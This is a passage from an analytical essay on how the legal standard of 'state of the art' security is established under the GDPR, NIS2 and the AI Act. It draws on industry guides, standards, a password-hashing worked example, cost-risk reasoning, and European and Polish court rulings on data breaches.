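Some of the guide's criteria for manufacturers also favour established companies. A manufacturer should have the finances to guarantee future versions, and should control all the security functions without relying on other suppliers. A small open-source project might fail both tests and still produce the most effective tool available. These criteria help a buyer choose a reliable supplier, but they have little to do with whether a technique is state of the art.

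The guide is therefore better evidence that a measure is on sale than that a company needs it. A claim in the guide carries more weight when a body with nothing to sell agrees, or when the claim runs against the contributors' commercial interest, for instance when the guide recommends a free alternative to a paid product.

Clyde & Co reports that auditors and procurement departments frequently refer to the guide, and predicts that authorities and courts will most likely rely on it. The firm cites no judgment that relies on it. TeleTrusT itself calls the guide a starting point that does not replace legal or technical advice on individual cases.

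### What the official sources add

Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 is the only official source discussed here that directly imposes duties on private companies. It sets out what NIS2's security measures mean for cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, social networks and several other kinds of digital business. Its annex sets detailed requirements for matters such as logging, backups and access rights. Where the annex qualifies a requirement with "where appropriate" or "to the extent feasible", a company that decides not to apply it must document its reasons.

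Even under this regulation, companies must still establish what the state of the art is. As far as feasible, they must use "state-of-the-art authentication methods" that suit the risk, and they must take the state of the art into account when they review their cryptography policies. A cloud provider that follows the whole annex would still have to decide whether login codes sent by text message are good enough for its administrators.

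For a hospital or an electricity company, the regulation is only evidence of the state of the art. In August 2026, the association TeleTrusT asked how far the regulation's principle of independent and reliable monitoring systems could serve as a guide to the state of the art for companies outside its scope. The question appears in *Fragen zu NIS2 Umsetzung* (2026), its list of questions about putting NIS2 into practice. The answer should be that it can help to show what is practicable. If the Commission requires a measure of every cloud provider in the EU, a hospital will find it hard to argue that the measure is unusual. It may still argue that the measure does not suit its systems or its risks.

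ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published non-binding technical guidance on the regulation in June 2025. For each requirement, it offers advice on implementation, examples of evidence that a company could show an auditor, and references to matching standards. The examples are the most useful part here, because they give a company a fair idea of what an inspector may ask to see. A company that departs from the guidance should be ready to explain why its own measure works at least as well.

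The most authoritative guidance on the GDPR comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* apply the continuing duty even to systems that were already running when the GDPR took effect. Mondaq's *New European Data Protection Board Guidance On Data Protection By Design* summarises the EDPB's position as requiring controllers to keep up with what is available on the market. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Data protection by design and by default* adds that controllers' regular reviews must cover what their processors do.

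The guidelines give little detail on which measures qualify. The Board treats recognised standards and certificates as possible but not conclusive indications of the state of the art. Courts do not have to follow the guidelines, but the authorities that wrote them also investigate complaints and impose fines, so ignoring them is risky for a company.

German sector standards are more specific. Operators of critical infrastructure and their associations can propose a security standard for their sector, and the BSI decides whether it is suitable. The water sector's standard was the first, in August 2017. According to Bartels and colleagues, it consists of an information sheet and a security manual, which the sector updates every year, and builds on the BSI's catalogue of baseline protections. In a draft guide to writing such standards, the BSI recommended steps much like the first ones in the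 procedure above: define the scope and the protection goals, assess the sector's vulnerabilities, analyse the risks, and derive suitable measures.

An approved sector standard carries great weight in Germany because the authority that supervises the operators has accepted it, but it has limits as a measure of the state of the art. Bartels and colleagues complain that it is unclear how the water sector chose its measures and by what criteria the BSI approved them. The BSI's draft guide also told sectors to consider operators' costs, so a standard may leave out an effective measure because small waterworks could not afford it. An operator with more money, or in another country, cannot assume that the standard describes the best available protection.

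### Where standards fall behind

A company that follows a current formal standard has good evidence that it does what most of the profession considers sound, but weaker evidence that nobody sells anything better. Bartels and colleagues associate written standards mainly with the generally accepted rules of technology. Standards are public, detailed and widely agreed on, but reaching that agreement takes time. ISO/IEC 27002, the international catalogue of security controls, came out in a new edition in 2013 and not again until 2022.

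More frequent revisions don't entirely solve the problem. The 2023 edition of the TeleTrusT guide still cites a figure from a 2017 report to support multi-factor authentication. It also recommends disk encryption products for Windows 7 and 8, although Microsoft had ended general support for Windows 7 in January 2020 and for Windows 8.1 in January 2023. Under the guide's own life cycle, companies should stop using products that manufacturers no longer support.

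Some documents include expiry dates for their recommendations. The BSI's technical guideline on cryptography, TR-02102-1, recommends encryption methods and specifies how long each key length should remain suitable. A company that relies on it therefore knows in advance when to review its choice. Attackers may still advance faster than the BSI expected, as the factoring records of 2026 suggest.

For AI systems, the relevant standard is prEN 18282, a draft on cybersecurity that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing to support Article 15 of the AI Act. In 2026 the draft reached public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. Providers who follow the standard will be presumed to comply only once the finished text has been published and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, the draft is evidence of what a group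 of specialists considered good practice when they wrote it. A finished standard will probably be better evidence under the AI Act than under the GDPR, because Article 8(1) of the AI Act refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art.

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), by Junklewitz and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, concludes that a standard cannot supply a defence that has not been invented. It finds that the state of the art for securing AI models has limits, and says that some AI technologies might not be ready for high-risk uses unless developers compensate for the weaknesses in other ways. It recommends protecting the whole system by combining ordinary security with controls specific to AI, rather than expecting the model to withstand every attack by itself.

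Suppose a company looks for a way to make a model immune to maliciously worded inputs and finds only research prototypes and filters that attackers regularly bypass. It should conclude that no measure achieves that goal. It should then change the goal, for example to limiting what an attacker can do after fooling the model, and run the procedure again. It may find mature measures for this, such as restricting which files and accounts the model can reach. The new chapter on AI in the TeleTrusT guide does not refute the Joint Research Centre's finding, because a control can be worth having even though attackers sometimes get past it.

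### A worked example: storing passwords

Password storage is a good worked example because several bodies have published numbers for it over 25 years. To be able to check passwords at login, a company runs each one through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform and impractical to reverse, and stores the result with a random value that differs for each account. A thief who copies the database cannot read the passwords and has to hash likely ones and compare the results with those stored.

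Ordinary hash functions are so fast that a thief can test billions of password guesses a second. PBKDF2, a widely used method for storing passwords, slows this down by repeating the calculation many times. Doubling the number of repetitions, called the iteration count, doubles the computation needed for each of the thief's guesses and for each login, but a user will hardly notice an extra tenth of a second.

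The protection goal is to stop someone who has copied the login database from recovering most of the passwords before the company can detect the theft and reset them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, recommended at least 1,000 iterations in 2000. NIST gave the same minimum in 2010 and raised it to 10,000 in June 2017. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, recommended 310,000 iterations of PBKDF2 with the SHA-256 hash function in 2021 and 600,000 in early 2023.

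The last column of the table assumes that version throughout. It also assumes that the thief has one graphics card that performs nine billion iterations a second, roughly the speed of a high-end card from 2022.

| Year | Source | Minimum iterations | Time to test a billion guesses against one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | IETF | 1,000 | 2 minutes |
| 2010 | NIST | 1,000 | 2 minutes |
| 2017 | NIST | 10,000 | 19 minutes |
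| 2021 | OWASP | 310,000 | 9.6 hours |
| 2023 | OWASP | 600,000 | 18.5 hours |

A company that set its PBKDF2 iteration count to 10,000 in the summer of 2017 would have had a good case that the setting was state of the art. Recognition was high, since NIST had just recommended the figure, and PBKDF2 had been in use for well over a decade.

The case weakened within months. In December 2017, Django, a free and popular toolkit for building websites, raised its default to 100,000, so anyone could get ten times the protection without paying for it. The higher count did not need a new track record, because the method was the same. A strict assessor would say that 10,000 stopped being state of the art then. A cautious one might wait for a recognised body to recommend a higher figure, which OWASP did in 2021. OWASP's figure was 31 times as high, so 10,000 was no longer defensible as state of the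 art after that.

The company could have defended 10,000 iterations for longer under the generally accepted rules of technology, because NIST's guidance kept that figure until August 2025. In a revision that month, NIST dropped the number and told organisations to make each guess as demanding to compute as practical and to increase that demand over time. Under the GDPR's higher "state of the art" standard, the NIST figure would have been a poor defence for a theft in 2022.

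Falling slightly short of OWASP's new minimum of 600,000 iterations matters much less than using 10,000, a sixtieth of it. A company that used 500,000 in March 2023 was below the minimum, but a thief would still have needed more than 15 hours to make the same billion guesses. The published figure is a benchmark, and falling a sixth short of it does not show that security was inadequate.

The comparison should also cover the hashing method, not only the iteration count. Argon2, which won an international competition for password hashing methods in 2015, makes each guess use a large amount of memory as well as computing time. Graphics cards can run thousands of simple calculations at once but do not have enough memory to run thousands of Argon2 guesses at once, so they lose much of their advantage. OWASP recommends a version of Argon2 first, and suggests PBKDF2 for organisations that need cryptography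 certified under US government rules. Argon2 is free and has been in use for years, so a company that chose PBKDF2 in 2023, even with 600,000 iterations, needed a reason, such as customers who insisted on certified methods.

Changing the setting does not by itself protect existing accounts. The company doesn't have the passwords, so it can usually recalculate a hash only when the user next logs in. Unused accounts keep the old count unless the company applies the new calculation on top of the old hash or forces a password reset. An assessor should check the stored records as well as the configuration file.

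In a finding dated 1 March 2023, the company could state that 10,000 iterations no longer met the goal and that it would move to Argon2, converting dormant accounts by wrapping the old hashes. It would cite OWASP's recommendation as evidence and set the next review for 1 March 2024, or earlier if OWASP, NIST or the BSI changed their advice. If the company had kept PBKDF2 for a customer, its reviewer in spring 2025 would have found that OWASP still recommended 600,000 iterations but Django had just raised its default to one million. Either figure was defensible, provided the company recorded which one it chose and why.

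## How cost and risk change what must be done

A company may not have to use Argon2 even if it is the best password protection on the market. The first step is to establish the state of the art, which is the same for every company that has to protect the same thing against the same attack. The second step is to decide how much of that protection a particular company must provide, given what the measure costs and what could happen without it.

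A company should record separately whether a measure is state of the art and whether the risk it would remove justifies its cost. For example, a company that decides against security keys can write that they are state of the art but would cost a great deal and remove little risk, and a regulator would have to address that argument. The company would weaken its case by writing that the keys "are not state of the art for a business of our size", because anyone could disprove that with a supplier's catalogue.

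### Whether cost can excuse a weaker measure

Nobody disputes that a company may choose the cheaper of two equally effective measures, but there is disagreement about what it must do when every effective measure is expensive. Besides money, the European Data Protection Board counts staff time as a cost, and ENISA counts the staff needed to run a measure.

Schmitz accepts that high costs can justify departing from the state of the art. The GDPR and NIS2 both list cost next to the state of the art, and there would be little point in listing it if it could never change the result. No measure removes all risk, so somebody has to decide where to stop, which is hard to do sensibly without knowing what the next improvement would cost.

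The EDPB is stricter. Its guidelines on Article 25 of the GDPR treat cost as a factor in how a controller implements data protection "rather than a ground to not implement it", and the chosen measures must prevent violations of the GDPR's principles "independent of cost". The best argument for this view is that somebody else bears the risk. When a clinic saves money on security, its patients are more exposed, and they had no say in the decision. A clinic that cannot afford to protect certain records can also choose not to keep them. *An Economic Analysis of Appropriateness under Article 32 GDPR* (Selzer, Woods and Böhme, 2021) lists stopping the processing among an organisation's options.

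The EDPB wrote its passage on cost for Article 25 and doesn't expressly extend it to Article 32, the security article. But the wording of Article 32 supports a similar conclusion. A company takes cost into account when it chooses its measures, but those measures must still ensure a level of security "appropriate to the risk". Article 21(1) of NIS2 has the same structure. The better reading is therefore that cost can excuse a company for falling short of the state of the art, but not for leaving people exposed to a serious risk. Login codes sent by text message may be enough for a firm with little worth stealing. But if they left patients' records easy to steal, a hospital could not defend using them by pointing to the price of security keys.

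### Whether the operator's own means count

The same measure can be a trivial expense for a bank and a ruinous one for a firm of ten people. On Schmitz's objective reading, this does not affect what the state of the art is, because the clauses mention cost separately. (She leaves room for one exception: a tool may not count as available if its only vendor offers it to competitors on abusive terms.)

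EU environmental law supports her argument by contrast. The directive on industrial emissions defines "available techniques" partly by their costs and by whether they are "reasonably accessible to the operator". EU legislators wrote the operator's position into the definition when they wanted it to count, and the GDPR contains nothing similar.

The operator's means could still count in the second step. In 2023, in a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, Advocate General Pitruzzella wanted courts to weigh the interests of the people affected against "the economic interests and technological capacity of the controller" (SCL, *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties*, 2023). An Advocate General's opinion is advisory, and the Court of Justice did not repeat his formula. According to Clifford Chance (2023), the judgment leaves controllers some discretion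 in choosing measures, but national courts must make sure that the measures provide the required level of security.

Separating "cost" from "ability to pay" resolves part of the disagreement. Selzer and colleagues interviewed 27 organisations in the EU in 2020 and used the answers to estimate what common measures would cost firms of different sizes. They estimated that setting up email encryption would cost about €4,400 for a firm of ten (€440 per employee) and about €232,000 for a firm of 5,000 (€46 per employee). The cost of implementation therefore depends on the firm's size, even if its ability to pay is ignored.

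The totals show a much wider gap, but they can mislead. For high-risk processing, recurring costs came to at least €7,800 a year per employee in the small firm and €516 in the large one. Most of the small firm's cost is the €73,800 a year it spends on having someone register visitors at the gate during the day, which few firms of ten people would need.

A small clinic can fairly argue that a measure would cost it more per patient than it would cost a hospital. Its argument is weaker if it says only that it is short of money, because its finances are not part of the cost of implementing the measure. The EDPB also says that Article 25 binds both small businesses and multinationals.

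NIS2 names an entity's size as a factor in judging whether measures are proportionate. A regional electricity supplier with 60 employees can therefore rely on its size directly, whereas a controller under the GDPR would have to present the same point as one about cost. Size can also count against a company, since a supplier with 6,000 employees will struggle to explain why nobody watches its network at night. The directive also lists exposure to risk and the severity of incidents, including their effect on society. If an incident at the small supplier could black out a city, that risk largely outweighs its small size. NIS2 does not apply to most firms with fewer than 50 employees, so the smallest firms rarely need to argue about size.

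### Teichmann's reading of the AI Act

*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes a more structured test for high-risk AI systems. The test comes from safety regulation and requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The idea is familiar from British workplace law. In 1949 the English Court of Appeal held, in a case about a death in a coal mine, that an employer may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Safety engineers usually sort risks into three bands: those that are intolerable whatever the cost of reducing them, those so small that nobody need act, and those in between, which are tolerable once they are as low as reasonably practicable.

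Teichmann places the AI Act's prohibited uses in the top band, high-risk systems in the middle and minimal-risk systems at the bottom. For the middle band, the state of the art shows what is practicable at a given time. A provider must adopt current protections unless the burden would be grossly disproportionate. As better methods appear, it may leave less risk in place. Teichmann's example is an AI system that balances load on an electricity grid. If similar systems elsewhere have dealt with a rare cause of outages, a provider that has not done so probably fails the test. If nobody knows how to deal with that cause, the provider can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable for now.

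Parts of the Act fit this account. The Act allows some risk to remain if it is "judged to be acceptable". Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and recital 64 calls for measures that are "proportionate and effective". A provider would struggle to apply those words without considering how burdensome a measure is.

But none of the provisions that Teichmann relies on mentions cost or gross disproportion. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", and a very expensive fix can be technically feasible. Teichmann treats "as far as possible", which appears elsewhere in the Act, as synonymous with ALARP. But the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, distinguished the two because ALARP involves economic considerations and the device directives' "as far as possible" did not allow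 them. The source he cites for the gross disproportion test is a paper on investment risk, which is not evidence of what EU legislators intended.

The framework is therefore more lenient than the statute in one respect and stricter in another. It lets a provider reject a feasible fix because of its price, which the design duty in Article 9 does not. But it excuses a provider only from grossly disproportionate burdens, whereas ordinary proportionality excuses any excessive burden. A provider that rejects a feasible design change purely because of its price should not rely on the framework. It is a safer guide for cybersecurity under Article 15, since a provider that has taken every measure short of a grossly disproportionate one has a good case that its security is appropriate.

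### When the security tool is itself a risk

Some of the most effective security tools work by collecting more personal data. Nusselder (2025), in *Scrutinising the interplay between data protection and cybersecurity*, calls this a paradox within Article 32 of the GDPR, because tools installed to protect personal data also put it at risk. She argues that the open-ended phrase "state of the art" hides this conflict, and she wants the legislature to decide explicitly how to balance security and data protection.

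Suppose a clinic wants to catch employees who copy patient files. One product raises an alarm when somebody downloads an unusual number of records. Another records every employee's screen all day and keeps the recordings for a year. If the second catches more thieves, it would be the better choice if effectiveness against that threat were the only criterion. But the recordings also contain employees' private messages and images of the patient files, which gives an intruder a second place to steal the files from. Article 32 refers to the risks to "natural persons", which includes staff as well as patients, so the clinic may well have to choose the alarm even if it catches fewer thieves.

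The GDPR offers some guidance in recital 49, which accepts the processing of personal data for network security to the extent "strictly necessary and proportionate". This gives the clinic a test but no way to know whether a given product passes it, so Nusselder's complaint still has force. The clinic may face claims from patients after a theft if it monitors too little, and from its own staff if it monitors too much. Nusselder adds that such an open-ended duty is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's broad right to compensation for non-material damage, such as distress. When a company compares tools, it should therefore record what personal data each one collects and count the added risk against that tool.

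### A worked example: a joinery and a clinic

Two hypothetical businesses, a joinery and a psychotherapy clinic, each have ten employees and 400 clients whose details appear in their email. A breach at the joinery would cost its customers an average of €50 each in nuisance and minor fraud, or €20,000 in total. A breach at the clinic would cost its patients an average of €5,000 each, or €2 million in total, because the emails discuss their therapy.

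Both firms can add three measures, one after another. The costs of the first two are Selzer and colleagues' averages for a ten-person firm, with the set-up cost spread over five years. The other numbers are invented.

| Measure added | Cost per year | Yearly chance of a breach | Harm avoided per year, joinery | Harm avoided per year, clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections between mail servers | €256 | Falls from 3% to 1% | €400 | €40,000 |
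| Encryption of the messages themselves | €1,088 | Falls from 1% to 0.2% | €160 | €16,000 |
| Monitoring of the mail system day and night | €25,000 | Falls from 0.2% to 0.1% | €20 | €2,000 |

The harm avoided is the fall in probability multiplied by the total harm. For the joinery's first measure, that is 2% of €20,000, or €400.

On these figures, the joinery only needs to encrypt its connections. Encrypting its messages would cost almost seven times the harm avoided, although a lawyer could still argue about whether that is *grossly* disproportionate under Teichmann's test. The clinic needs both kinds of encryption and could not use its small size as an excuse, because encrypting its messages avoids almost 15 times as much harm as it costs. Even the clinic does not need the monitoring. Holding very sensitive data raises the level of security a company owes, but doesn't oblige it to buy every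 available security measure.

The harm figures are guesses, but the clinic should encrypt its messages unless the average harm per patient is below €340, so even a very poor estimate would give the same answer. The joinery's case for encrypting its connections is less secure, because it fails if the harm per customer is below €32, which is not far from the assumed €50. Since the measure costs €256 a year, buying it would still be wiser than debating the estimate.

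The calculation uses the harm to clients, and a firm that counted only its own losses would get a very different result. Selzer and colleagues estimated that a small company could expect a GDPR fine once every five million years, at an average of €5,600, so its expected fine is less than a cent a year. If expected fines were all that counted, neither firm would encrypt anything. Selzer and colleagues also tried a 25% likelihood of a violation, and used fines, compensation and legal costs to measure the harm. The expected loss for a small organisation was then €2,230, still well below what the measures cost, and they suggested that small organisations appear to overspend. That follows only if these payments are a fair measure of harm, and they acknowledge that they are not. In eight of the 13 compensation cases they examined, the court awarded nothing. They also stress that the GDPR does not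 allow a purely economic weighing in favour of cost.

An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A mean of €5,000 could describe 400 patients who are each moderately distressed, or a few who lose their jobs or custody of their children while the rest notice nothing. The probability for the clinic should likely have started above the 3% used for both firms, because therapy notes are useful for blackmail, unlike a list of people who bought bookshelves.

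The method works worst when breaches are rare and the harm would be enormous. The clinic can at least estimate its risk from what has happened to other clinics. A company holding a frontier AI model's weights has no long record of thefts to estimate the probability from, and experts disagree widely about the harm a thief could do. The company could justify almost any security budget by choosing different but defensible estimates.

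## How courts have tested security measures after a breach

The clinic made its estimates before anything had gone wrong, but a judge usually faces the same questions after a breach, knowing how the thief got in and who suffered. The leading EU judgment on these questions arose from the hack of Bulgaria's tax agency. Porcedda (2024), in an academic commentary, calls it the first judgment of the EU's top court to deal with data breaches under the GDPR.

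### The Bulgarian tax agency

On 15 July 2019, the media revealed that somebody had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data online. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One, whom the judgment calls VB, asked for 1,000 leva, about €510. Nobody had yet misused her data, but she said she feared that somebody would, or that criminals might blackmail, assault or kidnap her.

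The agency produced documents to show that it had taken every necessary precaution, and argued that it could not be liable for an attack by outsiders. The administrative court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because VB had not proved that the agency had neglected its security, which she could hardly have done because she knew nothing about its servers. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred five questions to the Court of Justice of the EU, which answered them in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21.

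The Bulgarian judges first asked whether a successful hack is enough to show that security was inadequate. The Court held that it is not. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk", which means reducing the risk of breaches, not eliminating it. The GDPR also requires controllers to demonstrate that they complied, which they could never do after a breach if the breach itself proved that security was inadequate. The breach is still evidence, and a judge may ask how the attacker got in and expect a convincing explanation of why reasonable precautions did not stop the attack.

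The judgment's answer to the second question, how closely a court must look, has two stages. The court first identifies the risks of a breach, including how likely and how serious they were. It then checks whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art and the other factors in Article 32. The court has to examine the substance of the measures, how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice, so even an excellent password policy is little defence if nobody enforced it.

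The Court sided with VB on the third question, holding that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. It based this on the GDPR's principle of accountability, and added that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove what went wrong in someone else's computer systems. The rule matters most when the state of the art is in doubt. If a judge has heard all the evidence and still cannot decide whether login codes sent by text message were good enough for a tax agency in 2019, the agency loses on that point.

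The Bulgarian court had also asked whether an expert's report was "necessary and sufficient" proof. The GDPR has no rules on expert evidence, so national procedure governs it, within limits. The Court of Justice of the EU said that a national rule that always required a report would probably make it too hard for people to enforce their rights. A report may be unnecessary, for example if an independent authority has recently reviewed the same measures. The review has to be recent because controllers must keep their measures up to date. A court also may not treat a favourable report as settling the case, because the judge must assess the measures objectively.

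A controller does not escape liability just because criminals carried out the attack, so the agency's argument about outsiders failed too. The controller has to prove that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage, which it can do by showing that its own failing did not contribute to the damage. If the agency had neglected to encrypt its laptops but the hackers had come in through its website, the missing encryption would breach Article 32 but would not entitle VB to compensation.

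Fear of misuse can count as damage, but the claimant has to prove it, and the national court has to check that the fear is well founded in her circumstances. A court may therefore find a controller's security inadequate and still award a particular claimant nothing.

### What the judges said about the state of the art

The judgment lists the state of the art among the factors for the second stage but never explains it. Advocate General Pitruzzella had tried to explain it in his opinion of April 2023. He treated the phrase as limiting the duty to what is reasonably possible when a controller puts its measures in place. He also accepted that sophisticated criminals may get past measures that were state of the art. His opinion refers to the solutions that current science, technology, engineering and research offer, which resembles the highest German level, but the words "reasonably possible"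 bring his standard closer to the middle level.

The GDPR's security duty lasts as long as the processing does. His choice of date therefore makes most sense if each review of the measures counts as a new decision, which a court judges by what was possible when it was made.

Claimants will probably quote two other passages, which do not create a duty to buy every available defence. The Court of Justice of the EU wrote that measures must be intended to avoid breaches "in so far as it is at all possible", and that controllers should be encouraged "to do everything in their power" to comply. Read alone, these words would leave no room for cost, but in the same judgment the court repeatedly lists cost among the factors and accepts that some risk will remain.

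### Later rulings from Luxembourg

The Court of Justice has since applied the same approach to mistakes by staff. In January 2024 it ruled on a case in which employees of a German electronics shop had mistakenly given one customer's purchase and credit documents to another. It held that the error did not by itself prove that the shop's measures were inadequate, and that a purely hypothetical fear of misuse was not damage if the other customer had never read the papers. But in April 2024, in a case against the legal publisher juris, the Court ruled that a controller cannot escape liability merely by saying that an employee ignored instructions, and must make sure that employees follow them.

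In December 2023, in a case about the property company Deutsche Wohnen, the Court also held that an authority may fine a controller only for an infringement that was intentional or negligent. This should protect a company that lacked a defence whose importance nobody could have recognised at the time, but it does little for a company that never looked into which defences it needed.

The Court said most about available technology in its ruling of 2 December 2025. A user of a Romanian marketplace website had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The operator, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. The Court held that Russmedia was a controller of the data in the advertisement and had to take security measures against such copying. In doing so,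 Russmedia had to consider the technical means that current knowledge offered for blocking the copying of online content.

The ruling makes searching for possible security measures part of the legal duty. It does not require an operator to make copying impossible, which no website can do because anyone who can see a page can photograph the screen.

### Morele.net

The Bulgarian case left open how a regulator should establish the state of the art before it imposes a fine. Polish courts have argued about that for years in a case against Morele.net, which runs online shops.

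In November 2018, an attacker used phishing to gain access to the data of more than two million Morele.net customers. According to *Morele.net is punished with a record penalty*, an account by the law firm Dudkowiak, the attacker then texted them asking for one złoty to complete their orders. The texts linked to a fake payment page that could capture their login details. In December, the company reported a second leak, which included information from customers' loan applications.

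| Date | Body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2019 | Data protection authority (UODO) | Fine of PLN 2,830,410 |
| 3 September 2020 | Administrative court in Warsaw | Fine upheld |
| 9 February 2023 | Supreme Administrative Court | Judgment and fine overturned |
| 17 January 2024 | UODO | New fine of PLN 3,819,960 |
| 16 September 2024 | Administrative court in Warsaw | New fine upheld |

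In its first decision, the authority found that the company's measures did not suit the risk and that the company had no proper procedure for responding to unusual network traffic, according to UODO's *PLN 2.8 mln fine for insufficient organisational and technical safeguards* (2019). The Warsaw court agreed and accepted that the measures had proved ineffective, according to the summary in beinsured.pl's *Court dismissed an appeal against the decision of the president*. That reasoning alone would not be enough under the Bulgarian case, because every measure that an attacker gets past has proved ineffective on that occasion.

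The Supreme Administrative Court overturned the fine because the authority had refused Morele.net's request to appoint an expert. The authority's president quoted the judgment in a letter of protest to the court's president in March 2023 (Nowak, 2023). According to the letter, the court doubted that the authority had the specialist knowledge to judge a business of this size, or had dealt with similar cases before. The court also discounted the experience of the authority's staff because they had gained it under the previous law, which contained nothing like Article 32.

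Nowak replied that his office had inspected computer systems for almost 25 years and that the old law had also required appropriate security. He argued that if experience from before the GDPR did not count, no expert in Poland could have qualified in 2019 either. This is a good answer, because a specialist who knows whether a login page resists phishing keeps that knowledge when parliament replaces the statute. His other complaint, that the court had attacked the authority's independence, is weaker, since a court can ask a regulator to prove its technical findings without dictating them.

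The company wanted the proposed expert to say whether its measures matched the standards of online retailers of a similar size and type. That question is about common practice, so a yes would not have shown that the measures were state of the art. A party that asks for expert evidence under Article 32 should also ask which better measures were on the market at the time and what they would have cost.

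In the second round, the authority again appointed no expert. UODO's *The President of the Personal Data Protection Office again fined Morele.net company* (2024) says the 2023 judgment let the authority choose between an expert and a written internal analysis that the company could challenge. The authority had its own staff write an analysis. They found that Morele.net had left some data unencrypted, had no two-factor authentication and had not assessed the risk of letting people log in from a public network. The company also lacked the means to monitor traffic and react to suspicious activity, and was unsure whether the intruder had taken data or which data. Morele.net admitted that it had been a mistake not to have suitable safeguards.

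Morele.net objected that the analysts were biased and should be excluded. The authority answered that, by this argument, none of its employees could handle the case. In *Morele.net's Statement Regarding the UODO Communication*, the company said the authority had failed to correct the defect for which the court had overturned the first fine. The Warsaw court disagreed. According to UODO's *The Voivodeship Administrative Court dismissed the complaint Morele.net against the decision* (2024), the court held that the authority had reconsidered the request for an expert, given sufficient reasons for refusing it and put its analysis on the file. The court also found that the staff were competent to judge the measures.

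Under this ruling, a Polish authority may therefore determine the required level of security without an outside expert, provided it writes down its technical reasoning and explains why it needs no other evidence. The judgment may not be final, because the company announced in *Morele.net Comments on UODO Communication* that it would appeal, and no decision on an appeal appears to have come out by early December 2026. According to the passages that Nowak quotes, the authority should have granted the request for an expert. That is harder to reconcile with relying on an internal analysis than the authority's summary suggests.

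The EU court's ruling in the Bulgarian case, ten months after the Supreme Administrative Court's decision, gives the authority some support. If an authority's review can make an expert report unnecessary in a claim for damages, it would be odd if the authority always needed an expert for the review itself. But the EU court was discussing evidence before judges in such claims, and it left most of the rules to national law.

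An internal analysis does not solve the problem that the same office investigates, supplies the expertise and imposes the fine. This matters less when the failings are elementary. No outside expert is needed to explain why customer data should have been protected by more than a password in 2018. If the dispute were about a new defence on which specialists disagreed, a written opinion from the authority's own employees would carry much less weight, and refusing to hear an outside expert would be harder to justify.

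Morele.net's success in court in 2023 has so far been followed by a second fine about 35% higher than the first. UODO says the decision to impose the second fine was its first to use the European Data Protection Board's 2023 guidelines for calculating fines.

### Fortum and Virgin Mobile

In *III OSK 445/23* (2026), Poland's Supreme Administrative Court (Naczelny Sąd Administracyjny) again considered how much technical evidence a regulator needs. The case concerned the energy supplier Fortum, whose customers' documents were in a digital archive run by another company, Pika. In April 2020, after Fortum complained that the archive was slow, Pika set up an additional database and filled it with real customer data without properly configuring the firewall. According to the regulator's account in the judgment, the database was exposed for almost four days. More than 50 internet addresses connected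 to it, and somebody copied the data overnight. Fortum learned of the problem when two internet users reported that they could access the database.

The authority fined Fortum PLN 4,911,732 as controller and Pika PLN 250,135 as processor. In October 2022, the Warsaw administrative court annulled both fines. It told the authority to find out what had been technically possible for Fortum, what the standards and practices were for changing IT systems, and whether audits would have helped.

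The Supreme Administrative Court reversed this judgment on 6 February 2026. It held that the authority had already established every important fact and did not need to make further findings on points that were undisputed or fully explained. According to UODO's *The controller and the processor are responsible for the processing* (2026), the authority took the benchmark from ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, the international information security standards, which advise against using real data in tests unless it has the same protection as in live systems.

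Fortum also supplied evidence against itself when it told the authority that Pika should have analysed the risks of such a change, presented alternatives and prepared a detailed security plan. Fortum had run its own tests before earlier changes went live. The authority could therefore compare what happened in April 2020 with the company's own account of good practice, as well as with the ISO standards. A controller's internal procedures are useful evidence of what it considered feasible, and they hurt its case if it did not follow them.

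The ruling depended on the file being complete and the facts being simple, so regulators may still need experts in other cases. The authority also argued that the lower court had wrongly moved the burden of proof from the companies to the authority. The judges rejected this argument because the lower court had said nothing of the kind. They therefore left open how the GDPR's accountability principle fits with a Polish authority's ordinary duty to establish the facts. The court sent the case back to Warsaw without reinstating the fines, with an instruction to accept the findings of fact as complete.

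In a case about the mobile operator Virgin Mobile, the Supreme Administrative Court considered how long a security failure had lasted. An intruder had obtained the data of more than 114,000 customers, and the company reported the breach in 2019. According to UODO's *The controller should regularly assess and test the security measures in place* (2026), the court confirmed on 7 May 2026 that the company had been obliged to test its security regularly from 25 May 2018, the first day the GDPR applied. The intrusion brought to light an infringement that had begun well before the company reported the breach and continued until it obtained a certification on 22 July 2020.

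### Falsified invoices in Germany

Some German disputes concern a specific measure, email encryption. Transport encryption protects a message as it travels between mail servers, but the servers can read it. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device encrypts the message and only the recipient can decrypt it. Almost every business uses transport encryption, but few use end-to-end encryption with ordinary customers because both sides have to set it up.

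On 18 December 2024, the higher regional court of Schleswig-Holstein ruled on a dispute over an invoice for more than €15,000 that a building contractor had emailed to a private customer. Criminals had replaced the bank details, so the customer's payment went to them, and the contractor sued for its money. The court agreed that the customer still owed the debt, since the contractor had never received the payment, but held that she could claim the same amount as damages under the GDPR and so did not have to pay again.

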